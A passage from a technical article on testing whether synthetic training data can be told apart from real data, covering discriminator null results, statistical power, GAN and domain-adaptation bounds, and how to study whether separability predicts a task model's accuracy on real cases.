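Anyone who tried only the networks with random weights would have concluded that the generated images were almost perfect. With just 400 test images, the ViT-S with a true accuracy of 52.66% would have reached significance at the 5% level only about 28% of the time. Longer training might have helped these networks, since You and colleagues chose a short training run with the pretrained ones in mind. But that possibility doesn't make the null result evidence that the images were almost perfect, because a network also misses a difference it could compute but hasn't learned to.

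The result can also depend on which network is used as the classifier. When You and colleagues tested how well classifiers could tell apart images from the smallest and largest versions of EDM2, another diffusion model, ResNet-50 reached 75% accuracy, but ConvNeXt-T reached only 57% and ViT-S 60%.

### An input that no longer contains the difference

Frozen embeddings can remove much of what separates the sources. You et al. trained a linear classifier on the frozen features of MAE and MoCo v3, two models that had learned from ImageNet without labels. It distinguished ImageNet photographs from images generated by U-ViT-H/2, a larger U-ViT model, with 92% accuracy using MAE features and 77% using MoCo v3 features, although MoCo v3 usually does better at recognising the objects in ImageNet. Networks trained on the images themselves reached 98% to 99.95%. On CIFAR-10, the frozen features gave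 only 65% to 73%. Part of the loss may come from the linear classifier, which can only use a weighted sum of the features.

A length limit on text can hide artifacts from the discriminator. If it reads only the first 400 words of a 900-word discharge summary, it misses any artifact in a medication list at the end. Lowercasing the text or removing punctuation also hides differences, which is misleading if the task model receives the original text.

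### When the task model can compute more than the discriminator

A *capacity mismatch* exists when the discriminator and the task model can compute different things. A null result covers only the differences that the discriminator can compute from its input. If the discriminator is a logistic regression on word counts and the task model is a large pretrained language model, the task model may rely on word order, the logic of a treatment plan, or other patterns that word counts do not show.

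The task model is also trained with the answers, so to exploit mark B it only has to learn that the sentence about a checked dose goes with an error. A discriminator without the answers has to detect the errors itself before it can find the same pattern, so it may score at chance even when the task model learns the artifact easily.

Research on GANs has put the limits of a small discriminator into mathematical form. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, measure the distance between two distributions P and Q by the best discriminator in a class F:

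d(P, Q) = the largest value of |E_P[D] − E_Q[D]| over all D in F

E_P[D] is the average output of discriminator D on cases from P. If D outputs 1 for "synthetic" and 0 for "real", this average is the share of cases it labels synthetic. The distance d is the largest difference between that share on synthetic cases and on real cases for any discriminator in the class, so the best balanced accuracy in the class is 1/2 + d/2. If d is 0.1, no discriminator in the class exceeds 55% balanced accuracy.

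Arora and colleagues show that this distance can be near zero even when the distributions are very far apart. The reason is that a class of limited size contains a limited number of distinct discriminators, and a long enough list of real cases can fool all of them at once. A simplified version of the argument goes as follows:

1. Draw m real cases at random, and let the generator do nothing but pick cases from this list.
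2. Take any one discriminator. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, the share of the list that it labels synthetic differs from the share among all real cases by more than ε with probability at most 2 × exp(−2mε²).
3. If the class contains N discriminators, the probability that any of them shows a difference above ε is at most 2N × exp(−2mε²).
4. Suppose ten numbers of 16 bits each define a discriminator, so N is 2^160. With m = 6,000 and ε = 0.1, the probability is below 1 in 1,000.

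A generator that only repeats 6,000 fixed summaries would thus almost certainly keep the balanced accuracy of every discriminator in this class at or below 55%. A larger test set would give a more precise estimate of that accuracy but wouldn't raise it. Holding a larger discriminator to the same limit takes a longer list of summaries, but the length grows only about in proportion to the number of parameters. For neural networks, *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (Arora and Zhang, 2017) gives a length on the order of p log p/ε², where p is the size of the discriminator.

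This result shows what can happen, but real generators might avoid it. Arora and Zhang looked for signs of it in GANs trained on more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities. By the birthday paradox, if a generator picks evenly from N images, a sample of about √N images will probably contain a duplicate. Arora and Zhang used a computer to select the most similar pairs in each sample, then judged by eye whether they were duplicates. For DCGAN, a common type of GAN, samples of about 400 faces contained a duplicate at least half of the time, which suggests that it could produce at most about 400², or 160,000, distinct faces. The duplicates were not copies of training photographs.

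When Arora and Zhang enlarged DCGAN's discriminator, the variety of the generated faces grew almost in proportion to its size before levelling off. They call this a crude first test. The result fits the theory, though a larger discriminator may also have helped the generator in other ways.

A discriminator that reads one case at a time is poorly suited to detecting repetition across cases, but developers can easily search for duplicates. If a generator picked 2,000 summaries at random from a list of 6,000, with repeats allowed, the result would contain about 333 identical pairs. Real generators vary the wording, so developers should also search for near-duplicates.

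The largest available discriminator may generalise poorly. According to *On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* (2017), a class of discriminators must be rich enough that a distance of zero implies identical distributions, but small enough that a distance measured on samples holds for the full distributions. With few real cases, a very flexible discriminator may memorise its training set and score near chance on new cases.

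### When the discriminator can compute more than the task model

Conversely, a discriminator can produce false alarms by detecting differences that the task model cannot use. If the task model reads only a table of drugs and doses extracted from each summary, a discriminator that reads the full text might separate the sources by punctuation that never reaches the task model. Even when both models read the same text, a large discriminator may find subtle differences that a small task model cannot represent.

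You et al. replaced the real CIFAR-10 training images with the same number of images from EDM, which pretrained networks had separated from real ones with 89% to 98% accuracy. They then trained image classifiers with FlexMatch and FreeMatch, two methods that need only a few labeled images. The error rate on real images rose from 4.97% to 5.85% with FlexMatch and from 4.90% to 5.94% with FreeMatch. These increases are only about one percentage point, although they amount to roughly a fifth more errors.

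These figures don't show whether the task models failed to learn the differences or learned them without much harm. They do show that the practical damage may be much smaller than a strong discriminator's score suggests. Adding EDM images to the real ones, instead of replacing the real ones with them, even lowered FreeMatch's error rate to 4.68%.

### People against classifiers on generated images

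Developers sometimes ask a panel of people to tell real cases from synthetic ones. People can miss differences, just as classifiers can, so a panel's failure is no better evidence that the sources are alike than a classifier's failure.

You and colleagues tested nineteen graduate students with substantial experience in machine learning. The students worked on large, high-resolution screens and could zoom in. Each of them judged 32 pairs of images in each of three tasks:

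- In pairs of an ImageNet photograph and an image by U-ViT-H/2, they had to find the photograph.
- In pairs of images by U-ViT-H/2 and DiT-XL/2, another diffusion model, they had to find the DiT image. They could look at reference images from both models.
- In pairs of images by the smallest and largest versions of EDM2, they had to choose the image of higher quality.

The classifiers clearly outperformed the students at separating photographs from U-ViT-H/2 images, with accuracies of 98% to 99.95%. They also separated images from the two diffusion models with 86% to 99.7% accuracy, while the students did little better than chance. The students did about as well as the classifiers only on the two EDM2 versions. As a check, You and colleagues trained the classifiers to separate two sets of images from the same generator, and accuracy was between 50.1% and 50.8%. The high scores therefore did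 not come from a general fault in the procedure.

The comparison was uneven because the networks trained on 100,000 images from each source, while the students had at most some reference images. People with more practice might do better. But the typical expert panel hasn't had that practice either, so the study is still a reason not to rely on such a panel.

You et al. then tested which parts of an image reveal that U-ViT-H/2 generated it. They cropped the 256 × 256 images to smaller and smaller central squares and trained a new ResNet-50 on each size. Accuracy was still 99.78% with 16 × 16 pixel squares. With 64 × 64 or 128 × 128 pixel squares from random positions, it averaged 99.97%. A 16 × 16 pixel patch shows very little of an object, so the network probably used local texture or traces of image processing. The experiment cannot show which.

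They also filtered the images by frequency. Low frequencies carry overall shapes and gradual changes in brightness, while high frequencies carry edges and fine texture. ResNet-50 remained accurate with only the high frequencies, and its accuracy was low only when the filter left just the very lowest ones. You and colleagues conclude that U-ViT-H/2 has learned coarse structure well and fine detail less well. That may be right, but such heavy filtering also leaves little information for telling the sources apart, so the low score is itself a null result. A task model trained on unfiltered images also receives the fine detail, which was enough for ResNet-50 to separate the sources.

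### Experts against injected bugs

*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) tests how well language models repair programs into which other language models have inserted bugs. To check whether the bugs look artificial, the researchers compared 100 programs from the benchmark with 100 from DebugBench, an older collection, choosing programs with the same numbers of bugs and similar programming problems. Judges with more than five years of Python experience saw each program and its task description in random order and labeled the bug as natural or inserted by a language model. They were right 55.0% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.1% to 61.7%, p = 0.179).

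The researchers report finding no evidence that experts can reliably tell the two kinds of bug apart. That is accurate, but the test had limited power. The judges gave 110 correct answers out of 200, and a two-sided test at the 5% level required 115 for a significant result. If their true accuracy was 60%, they had about a one-in-five chance of getting fewer than 115 right. If it was 55%, the chance was about three in four.

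It is also unclear whether the comparison group contained natural bugs. The paper describes DebugBench as a human-validated synthetic collection in one place and as drawn from real fixes in another. If the first description is correct, the study compared two kinds of synthetic bugs.

Another result in the paper suggests that the inserted bugs can be traced to the model that wrote them. On average, the tested models repaired 83.1% of the bugs written by GPT-5.1-Codex, but only 67.6% of those written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the underlying programs were comparable, the two models write different kinds of bugs, and at most one of them can match the distribution of natural bugs.

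The human study therefore supports only the claim that experts who read the programs one by one, without training on labeled examples, did not find most of the inserted bugs obviously artificial. This is useful for a benchmark that should look plausible to programmers, but it does not show that a model trained on such bugs would learn to find natural ones. A classifier trained on a few thousand programs from each source would be a stronger test.

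### Making a null result informative

Developers can narrow down the reasons for a score near chance in five steps.

1. **Calculate the power.** Before training, they work out from the number of real test cases which true accuracy the test would detect 80% of the time. With 200 test cases per source, it is about 0.56.
2. **Draw a learning curve.** They train the discriminator on, say, 50, 100 and 200 real cases, with synthetic cases in proportion, and score it on the same test set. If the score is still rising at the end, more training cases would probably raise it further. A flat curve near chance is ambiguous, because a classifier that cannot compute the difference also produces one.
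3. **Increase the capacity.** They start with logistic regression on word counts, then add pairs of words or use an ensemble of decision trees, and finally fine-tune a language model. With four classifiers, a threshold of 1.25% for each keeps the overall risk of a false alarm at 5% or less.
4. **Fine-tune the task model's backbone.** The backbone is the pretrained network on which the task model is built. Developers load a fresh copy, replace its output with the source label, and keep the task model's preprocessing and length limit. They should run it both with and without the answer as an extra input, since the task model sees the answers during training.
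5. **Run planted controls.** They use several kinds of control, each at several strengths.

Fine-tuning the backbone reduces the capacity mismatch but does not remove it. In the running example, the task model learns from 2,000 synthetic summaries, while the discriminator has only 200 real ones. The same network may therefore learn a pattern as the task model but miss it as the discriminator.

A planted control tests what the whole procedure can detect, given the size of its training set and the limits of its input. Developers insert the control into a chosen share of the synthetic cases, in both the training and the test set, and retrain the discriminator. They repeat this with different cases and random seeds, perhaps 50 times for each share, and count how often the score passes the threshold. The *detection limit* is the smallest share at which at least 80% of the runs pass. Developers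 also do runs without a planted control to see how often the score passes anyway. If much more than 5% of these runs pass, the sources already differ, and the developers should test the control on real cases alone by planting it in half of them.

The size of the test set limits how rare an artifact can be and still be detected. Suppose the control is a fixed phrase that never occurs in real summaries, and the discriminator has learned to label a summary synthetic only if it contains the phrase. With 200 test cases per source, a score significantly above chance (one-sided 5% level) requires at least 217 correct answers out of 400. The discriminator gets all 200 real summaries right, so at least 17 synthetic ones must contain the phrase. If 10% of synthetic summaries contain it, the discriminator reaches 217 about 80% of the time. At 5%, it almost never does. Counting the phrase directly would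 reveal the difference even at 5%, but only if somebody already suspected that phrase.

One kind of control is not enough, because a discriminator may find phrases easily and miss everything else. Developers should include a control that resembles mark B and one that narrows the range of errors. The results for the running example might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Planted difference | Detection limit, logistic regression on word counts | Detection limit, fine-tuned backbone |
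|---|---|---|
| A fixed phrase that never occurs in real summaries | 20% of synthetic summaries | 15% of synthetic summaries |
| A phrase in half of the summaries from each source, linked to errors only in the synthetic ones | Not found at any strength | Phrase in 80% of summaries with an error and 20% of those without |
| Too many tenfold overdoses among the errors | Not found at any strength | 90% of errors, against 10% in real summaries |

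With these figures, a null result from the logistic regression would be almost worthless as evidence about answer-linked artifacts. The fine-tuned backbone would have ruled out only the strong ones. Its result could be reported in one sentence:

> After fine-tuning on 200 real and 1,800 synthetic summaries, the task model's backbone distinguished real from synthetic summaries with a balanced accuracy of 0.52 (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.57) on 200 new summaries from each source. In at least 80% of control runs, the same procedure detected a fixed phrase planted in 15% of the synthetic summaries, and a phrase planted in 80% of the synthetic summaries with an error and 20% of those without. Weaker or different artifacts may remain.

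## What high separability implies in theory

When real and synthetic cases are separable, theory can give an upper bound on how much accuracy a task model could lose because of the difference. This bound can be informative for a small task model. For the large neural networks that many developers train, near-perfect separation makes the bound so high that it doesn't rule out any loss, however large, although ordinary training is very unlikely to produce the worst model the bound allows.

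### From accuracy to distance

Research on domain adaptation measures separability with a distance called the *H-divergence*, where H is a class of classifiers. It is twice Arora and colleagues' distance d, the largest gap that any classifier in H shows between the two sources. The H-divergence is 0 if no classifier in H does better than chance, and 2 if one separates the sources perfectly.

The best classifier in H is usually too hard to find. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2006), in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, used an ordinary trained discriminator in its place, which gives the *proxy A-distance*:

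proxy A-distance = 2(1 − 2e)

The term e is the discriminator's error on held-out cases, with equal numbers from each source. If the numbers are unequal, e is 1 minus the balanced accuracy. Ganin and colleagues train a linear classifier or a neural network on one part of the cases and measure e on the rest. An accuracy of 0.80 gives an e of 0.20, so the distance is 2(1 − 2 × 0.20) = 1.2.

### The Ben-David bound

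Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, use a related distance to limit a model's error after transfer. They write of a source domain and a target domain, which here are the synthetic and the real cases. For tasks with two possible answers and any task model h in a class H,

real error of h ≤ synthetic error of h + ½ d_HΔH + λ

- **Synthetic error** is the share of synthetic cases that h gets wrong. Developers can estimate it on held-out synthetic cases.
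- **d_HΔH**, the HΔH-divergence, concerns disagreements between candidate task models. For any two models in H, compare how often they disagree on synthetic cases with how often they disagree on real ones. The divergence is twice the largest such gap for any pair.
- **λ** is the error of the best joint hypothesis, the model in H with the lowest sum of synthetic and real error. λ is that sum, and estimating it takes real cases with answers.

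The proof compares h with the best joint hypothesis, h*:

1. If h is wrong on a real case, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree. The real error of h is therefore at most the real error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on real cases.
2. By the definition of the divergence, that rate is at most their disagreement on synthetic cases plus ½ d_HΔH.
3. If h and h* disagree on a synthetic case, one of them is wrong. Their disagreement on synthetic cases is therefore at most the sum of their synthetic errors.

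Adding the three steps gives the bound, because the two errors of h* sum to λ.

### The bound in the running example

Suppose a task model for discharge summaries can learn only three rules and their opposites. It can flag every summary, flag those with mark B (the sentence saying that somebody checked the dose), or check the doses itself and flag summaries with a dose error.

Checking the doses gives the right answer in both sources, so λ is 0. The mark B rule disagrees with it on 10% of the synthetic summaries and 50% of the real ones. No other pair of rules has a larger difference in disagreement between the two sources, so ½ d_HΔH is 40%. For a task model that has learned the mark B rule, the bound is 10% + 40% + 0 = 50%, which equals its error on the real summaries.

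We now add a rule that flags every summary with mark A (the spelling "milligrams"), and we assume that mark A occurs independently of mark B and of errors. This rule and the rule "flag nothing" disagree on 80% of the synthetic summaries and 20% of the real ones, so ½ d_HΔH rises to 0.60.

| Rule the task model has learned | Synthetic error | Real error | Bound without the mark A rule | Bound with it |
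|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag mark B | 10% | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| Check the doses | 0% | 0% | 40% | 60% |

The bound rose by 20 points, but neither task model's answers changed. Training would be unlikely to select the mark A rule, which is wrong on half of the synthetic summaries. The divergence still counts this rule because it covers every pair of models in H, regardless of their accuracy. The bound therefore allows an error of up to 60% for a task model that makes no mistakes.

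λ can also account for all of the harm. Suppose the task model cannot check doses and the mark A rule is not available. The remaining rules disagree equally often in both sources, so the divergence is 0. The best joint hypothesis is then the mark B rule, with λ = 10% + 50% = 60%. A discriminator limited to the same information would score at chance, even though the task model had learned a rule that is useless on real cases. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes more generally that reducing the divergence may not be enough if no hypothesis has a low error on both sources.

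### Why the bound does not predict the loss

Developers cannot compute the HΔH-divergence for a realistic model, so the next table uses the proxy A-distance as an imperfect substitute. It assumes that the task model has a 5% error on synthetic cases and that λ is 0.

| Discriminator's accuracy | Proxy A-distance | Half the distance | Resulting limit on real error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 5% |
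| 0.60 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 25% |
| 0.70 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 45% |
| 0.80 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 65% |
| 0.90 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 85% |
| 0.99 | 1.96 | 0.98 | over 100% |

If the classifier's accuracy is 0.80, the model's error on real cases could be anywhere from 0 to 65%. Once accuracy passes 0.75, half the distance exceeds 0.5, so even a model that guessed between two classes at random would stay within the limit. When separation is nearly perfect, the limit reaches 100%, the highest possible error.

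Substituting a trained discriminator's distance for the divergence is also invalid, because a guarantee needs an upper bound and this distance is a lower bound. Ben-David and colleagues point out that the discriminator may miss the best classifier in H, so its distance is at most the H-divergence, which is itself at most the HΔH-divergence. In their experiment on product reviews, they therefore used the distance to study the shape of the error curve, not to estimate the error.

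A discriminator can also make the opposite error and detect differences that do not affect the task model. The HΔH-divergence excludes these because it counts only differences that can change how often two candidate task models disagree.

This restriction helps less as the task model grows. Let T be a good task model and D a discriminator. A third model can combine them by giving T's answer when D outputs "synthetic" and the opposite answer when D outputs "real". T and the combined model disagree on exactly those cases that D labels real. If H contains both models, everything D can detect counts towards the divergence. A fine-tuned language model or a deep image network can probably represent such a combination, and near-perfect separation then makes the bound too loose to be informative.

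Small samples can make the 2010 bound uninformative even when the sources are not very separable. When developers estimate the divergence from m cases per source, the bound gains the term 4√((2v log(2m) + log(2/δ))/m), where v is the VC dimension, a measure of the complexity of H, and δ is the accepted risk that the bound fails. A linear classifier on 1,600 word counts has a VC dimension of 1,601. With 200 cases per source and δ = 0.05, the extra term is about 39, far above the maximum possible error rate of 1. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take almost 100 million cases from each source.

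Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, computed existing bounds of this kind for deep image classifiers. All of them were vacuous, and the terms for sample size caused much of the looseness.

The distance alone may not even rank options correctly. In the 2006 paper, Ben-David and colleagues trained a tagger, which labels each word with its part of speech, on 100 sentences from the Wall Street Journal and tested it on biomedical abstracts. They compared three ways of representing the words:

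| Representation | Proxy A-distance | Training loss | Error on biomedical text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original features | 1.796 | 0.003 | 25.3% |
| Random projection to 200 dimensions | 0.223 | 0.254 | 56.1% |
| Structural correspondence learning | 0.211 | 0.07 | 21.6% |

A distance of 1.796 corresponds to a discriminator accuracy of about 95%, and 0.223 to about 56%. The random projection made the two kinds of text almost inseparable, but it also discarded information the tagger needed, and the tagging error more than doubled. Structural correspondence learning, which describes words by how often they occur with features common to both kinds of text, kept the distance and the training loss low.

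### A bound for one trained model

Much of the bound's looseness comes from comparing every pair of candidate models when only one model will be used. According to *Transferability in Deep Learning* (2022), a measure called the disparity discrepancy gives a tighter bound by holding one model in each pair fixed.

In *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) bound how often a model trained on synthetic cases errs on real ones. They search for a *critic*, a second model that agrees with the trained model on synthetic cases and disagrees with it on real ones. The *disagreement discrepancy* is the rate of disagreement on real cases minus the rate on synthetic cases. The bound is the trained model's error rate on synthetic cases plus the largest discrepancy that a critic achieves, plus a term for sample size. Computing it requires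 real cases but not their answers.

In the running example, suppose the critic can use only the single rules listed earlier. A critic that flags every summary with mark A disagrees with the mark B rule on half of the summaries in each source, so its discrepancy is 0 and the mark A rule no longer inflates the bound. A critic that checks the doses has a discrepancy of 50% − 10% = 40%. The bound is again 50%, which is the true error.

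The method assumes that the true answers differ from the model's answers by no more than the critic's answers do. If the critic can use only mark B, it cannot represent a rule that checks doses. Every rule it can represent disagrees with the mark B rule equally often in both sources, so the largest discrepancy is 0, and the method would give an error limit of 10% when the true error is 50%. Rosenfeld and Garg argue that the assumption is reasonable for linear critics on the features of a deep network. Their bound held in almost all of their tests on image data, and they attribute the few failures to one type of learned representation.

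The critic is also hard to find, because training needs a smooth loss function in place of the count of disagreements. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that optimising earlier loss functions can fail to maximise the true discrepancy, which would make the bound too low. Optimising their own loss function gave a larger discrepancy in almost 80% of the settings they tested. With 200 held-out summaries from each source, the allowance for sample size adds about 19 percentage points to Rosenfeld and Garg's bound at 95% confidence.

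### Covered, partly covered and disjoint cases

In *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk begin by asking which real cases the generator could have produced. They assume that each case has two possible answers and that both sources follow the same labelling rule, meaning a given case has the same probability of each answer whether it is real or synthetic.

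Real cases are **covered** when the generator can produce every kind of case that occurs in reality and none is too rare, meaning that no kind is more than C times as common among real cases as among synthetic ones. A mistake that affects 0.1% of synthetic cases then affects at most C × 0.1% of real ones, or 2% if C is 20. Odunlami and colleagues show that under this condition the error on real cases approaches the lowest achievable error at the same rate as in ordinary learning, up to a constant factor.

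The guarantee weakens if the ratio of real to synthetic frequencies has no upper limit. If the squared ratio still has a finite average over the synthetic cases, and the model class can represent the true rule, halving the bound on excess error takes 256 times as many training cases instead of 16 times as many.

A discriminator's accuracy puts a lower limit on C. If a discriminator correctly labels a share p of the real cases, it must wrongly label at least p/C of the synthetic ones as real, so its balanced accuracy is at most 1 − 1/(2C). A true balanced accuracy of 0.99 therefore means that C is at least 50, so some kind of real case is at least 50 times rarer among the synthetic cases. That kind may be defined by something harmless, such as a placeholder for a name.

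Odunlami and colleagues tested the covered case by drawing synthetic points from a disk and real points from a ring inside it. Across 100 training runs for each source, networks trained on the disk improved at a rate similar to those trained on the ring. With few training points, the disk-trained networks' results varied much more, because sometimes hardly any synthetic points fell in the ring.

A generator may cover only part of the real distribution, never producing cases in a region where some real ones lie. A rule that gives the best answer wherever synthetic cases occur and the worst answer in the uncovered region has the same error on synthetic cases as the best rule, because the two differ only where there are no synthetic cases. If the model class is flexible enough to approximate this rule, it contains a model that is almost optimal on synthetic cases and almost as bad as possible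 on the uncovered real ones. No test on synthetic data, however large, can detect this failure. If 30% of the real summaries are uncovered and their answers are clear-cut, the model could get nearly all of that 30% wrong.

When the real and synthetic cases are **disjoint**, the generator covers no real cases, so the same argument applies to all of them. If the best possible rule has a 5% error on real cases, the class contains a model with nearly 95% error on real cases and almost optimal error on synthetic ones.

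The real and synthetic distributions are *mutually singular* if some set of cases contains all of the real probability and none of the synthetic probability. This condition is equivalent to perfect separation. A discriminator that labels the cases in that set real and all others synthetic makes no mistakes. Conversely, if a discriminator makes no mistakes, the cases it labels real form such a set.

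The equivalence applies to whole distributions, so a perfect score on a test sample doesn't rule out overlap. A discriminator that labels all of 400 test cases correctly could still have a true error of about 0.7%. In text, some overlap almost always exists in a strict sense, because a language model that samples from its full range of next words gives every text a positive probability. But the probability of a particular real summary may be so small that the guarantee for covered cases is useless. Sampling settings that exclude unlikely words can remove even this overlap.

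Disjoint distributions can be close together. If every real summary contained the placeholder "[NAME]" and no synthetic one did, the sources would be disjoint even if the rest of the text had the same distribution. The worst-case model would answer correctly without the placeholder and incorrectly with it, but nothing in the synthetic data would train a model to do that. Odunlami and colleagues make the same point using the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far the cases of one distribution must move to turn it into the other. This distance can be arbitrarily small for disjoint distributions, so a small distance doesn't by itself rule out the worst-case model.

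### A guarantee for models that change slowly

The worst-case model has to switch its answers abruptly between synthetic cases and nearby real ones. A *Lipschitz condition* rules this out by allowing a function's value to change by at most L × r over a distance r, where L is a constant.

The theorem applies this condition to both the model's score and the true log-odds of the answer. The sign of each determines the answer, and the size reflects how clear-cut it is. If the model answers a synthetic case correctly with a score of 3, and L = 2 for the score, then its answer cannot change within a distance of 3/2 = 1.5 from that case. If the true log-odds there are 2, with L = 4, the correct answer cannot change within a distance of 2/4 = 0.5. The model is therefore right about every case within 0.5 of this one.

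Each synthetic case that the model answers correctly limits its error in the surrounding neighbourhood in this way. The model's error rate on real cases exceeds the lowest achievable rate by at most the share of real cases outside all of these neighbourhoods. This guarantee can hold even when the real and synthetic sources do not overlap, provided the synthetic cases are close enough to the real ones.

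Developers can rarely calculate it, because they do not know the true log-odds or how fast these change. For text, they would also need a distance measure that places summaries close together only if their answers are similar. Changing one digit of a dose barely changes the text but can turn a correct prescription into a tenfold overdose, so the true answer may change very fast and the protected neighbourhoods may be tiny. Forcing the model's output to change slowly may also leave the model unable to represent the true rule.

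### Experiments on shifted points and generated images

Odunlami and colleagues tested how trained models perform as synthetic data stops covering the real data. They began with identical real and synthetic regions and moved the synthetic one away. When they moved it across the boundary between the two answers, one answer vanished from the training data, and error on real cases rose almost in one step to the level of guessing. Near that step, the best runs were still as accurate as possible, while the worst were at chance. When they moved it along the boundary, both answers remained equally common, and many runs still did well after the regions no longer overlapped, though results varied widely.

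The direction of the shift therefore mattered as well as its size, and a discriminator's score does not measure direction. For discharge summaries, a change in writing style might be like a shift along the boundary, whereas a generator that plants only obvious overdoses gives the model no examples near the boundary.

For a realistic test, the researchers took 10,400 photographs from eight ImageNet classes, four of big cats and four of bears. A vision-language model described each photograph, and four image generators used the descriptions as prompts. FLUX.2 [dev], Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Qwen-Image each recreated the full set, and HunyuanImage 3.0 generated 1,000 images, for a total of 32,200 generated images. A discriminator separated real from generated images almost perfectly. This suggests that the two sources barely overlap, but the paper does not mention matching the images'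 compression, so differences in file handling may explain part of the separation.

They then trained a classifier on generated images with correct labels and real images with inverted labels. Its error was about 0.5% on generated images and 99.25% on real ones. A developer who tested it only on generated images would have concluded that it was highly accurate.

Odunlami and colleagues stress that a classifier that inverts its answers only on real images would almost certainly never arise in normal training. It also adds little to the evidence from the discriminator, because it has to recognise which images are real in order to invert its answers on them. Anyone who knew the correct answers could label an image real whenever this classifier was wrong, with a balanced accuracy of 99.4%. The experiment does confirm that a single ordinary network can both classify images and recognise which are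 real, which makes the Ben-David bound vacuous for networks of this kind.

Results were much better with ordinary training. The researchers trained 90 architectures from 14 families, including convolutional networks and vision transformers, on generated images alone. For each generator, architectures with higher error on synthetic images also tended to have higher error on real ones. The correlation was strongest for Qwen-Image (r² = 0.92), where a straight-line relation between the two errors accounted for 92% of the variation in either one.

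This correlation supports using synthetic error to choose between architectures, but it does not show that the two errors were close. If every network's real error were twice its synthetic error, r² would still be 1. The architectures also ranged from simple to sophisticated, and a wide range of quality tends to raise r². The result also does not show how separability relates to failure, because all 90 networks for a given generator learned from equally separable images. Showing that would require comparing datasets or generators.

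### When the sources do not share a labelling rule

Planted answers can break the assumption of a shared labelling rule. Suppose the prompt asks for a summary with a medication error, but the generator writes an unusual dose that is correct. The case is labelled "error", but an expert would answer "no error". If this happens consistently with one drug, the task model learns to flag correct doses of that drug. The texts could still match real summaries perfectly, in which case the discriminator would score at chance, and full coverage would not help.

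Rosenfeld and Garg's bound and the analysis by Marchant and colleagues also assume one true labelling rule. The 2010 Ben-David bound allows for different rules, but it includes the conflict between them in λ, which developers cannot estimate without real answers.

The rule can also differ between sources for the task model even when it is the same for an expert. In the running example, every synthetic answer is correct, so anyone who checks the doses applies the same rule to both sources. A task model that can detect only mark B faces two rules, because a summary with the mark has a 90% chance of containing an error if it is synthetic and a 50% chance if it is real. Whether the assumption holds therefore depends on what the model can extract from its input, and developers have to test separately whether an artifact predicts the answer.

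## Whether high separability has predicted failure on real cases

In theory, a highly separable dataset can cause anything from no harm to total failure, so only experiments can show whether separability predicts failure in practice. The direct test is to compare several generators and check whether task models perform worse when trained on cases that are easier to tell from real ones. Few studies report both measurements for generated data. Most published correlations come from models trained on one kind of human-written text and tested on another, such as reviews of different products. In those studies, a discriminator's score has predicted the loss of accuracy moderately well, and comparing word frequencies has often worked about as well.

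### Designing a prediction study

Suppose the developers of the medication-error model write six versions of the generator's prompt, A to F. They set aside 200 real summaries as a fixed test set. For each version, they generate 2,000 summaries, half of them with an error, and take three measurements:

1. They train a new discriminator and record its AUC on held-out summaries.
2. They train a task model on the synthetic summaries and measure its accuracy on held-out synthetic ones (S→S).
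3. They measure the same task model's accuracy on the fixed real test set (S→R).

They also train one task model on the other 200 real summaries and test it on the fixed set (R→R). In these invented results, it scores 82%.

| Prompt version | AUC | S→S | S→R | Transfer gap | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 84% | 78% | 6 | 4 |
| B | 0.78 | 90% | 79% | 11 | 3 |
| C | 0.85 | 88% | 75% | 13 | 7 |
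| D | 0.91 | 95% | 77% | 18 | 5 |
| E | 0.96 | 97% | 72% | 25 | 10 |
| F | 0.99 | 98% | 76% | 22 | 6 |

*Spearman's rank correlation*, ρ, shows how well two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for the same order. If d is the difference between a version's two ranks and n is the number of versions, then without ties

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The rankings by AUC and by transfer gap differ only in the order of E and F, so Σd² = 2 and Spearman's ρ = 1 − 12/210 = 0.94. For AUC and shortfall, Σd² = 12 and ρ = 0.66.

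The shortfall is the more useful quantity to predict because it measures what the developers lose by training on synthetic cases. R→R is the same for every prompt version, so ranking the versions from smallest to largest shortfall also ranks them from best to worst on real cases. A study without a real-trained model can therefore still compute this rank correlation, but it can't show how large the shortfalls are.

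A correlation from six versions is very uncertain. If AUC and shortfall were unrelated, a ρ of 0.66 or more would still occur about 9% of the time. The approximate 95% interval for ρ runs from about −0.43 to 0.97. With 30 versions and the same ρ, it would run from 0.36 to 0.83. To calculate these intervals, convert ρ to z = ½ ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)), add and subtract 1.96 × √((1 + ρ²/2)/(n − 3)), where n is the number of versions, and convert back.

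The comparison has to be between generators or prompts, not between architectures trained on the same images, as in the study by Odunlami and colleagues.

### What can spoil the comparison

If the discriminator separates every generator's cases from real ones almost perfectly, the scores are all close to 1.0 and the ranking by separability is mostly noise. With 200 test cases per source, an AUC of 0.995 has a standard error of about 0.004, so it can't be told apart from 0.998. A weaker discriminator, such as a logistic regression on word counts, may spread the scores out. Developers should choose this discriminator before they see the task models' results, because otherwise they can try discriminators until one gives the correlation they hoped for.

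A comparison of only a few generators is weak evidence that separability predicts failure. Even if the two were unrelated, their rankings of four generators would agree perfectly 1 time in 24. Six prompts for one language model provide less evidence than six language models, because all six sets of cases share that model's tendencies. The measured accuracies are also noisy. With 200 real test cases, an accuracy of 77% has a standard error of 3 points, which is as large as many of the differences between prompt versions in the table. Testing every task model on the same real cases and averaging over several training runs make the comparisons less noisy.

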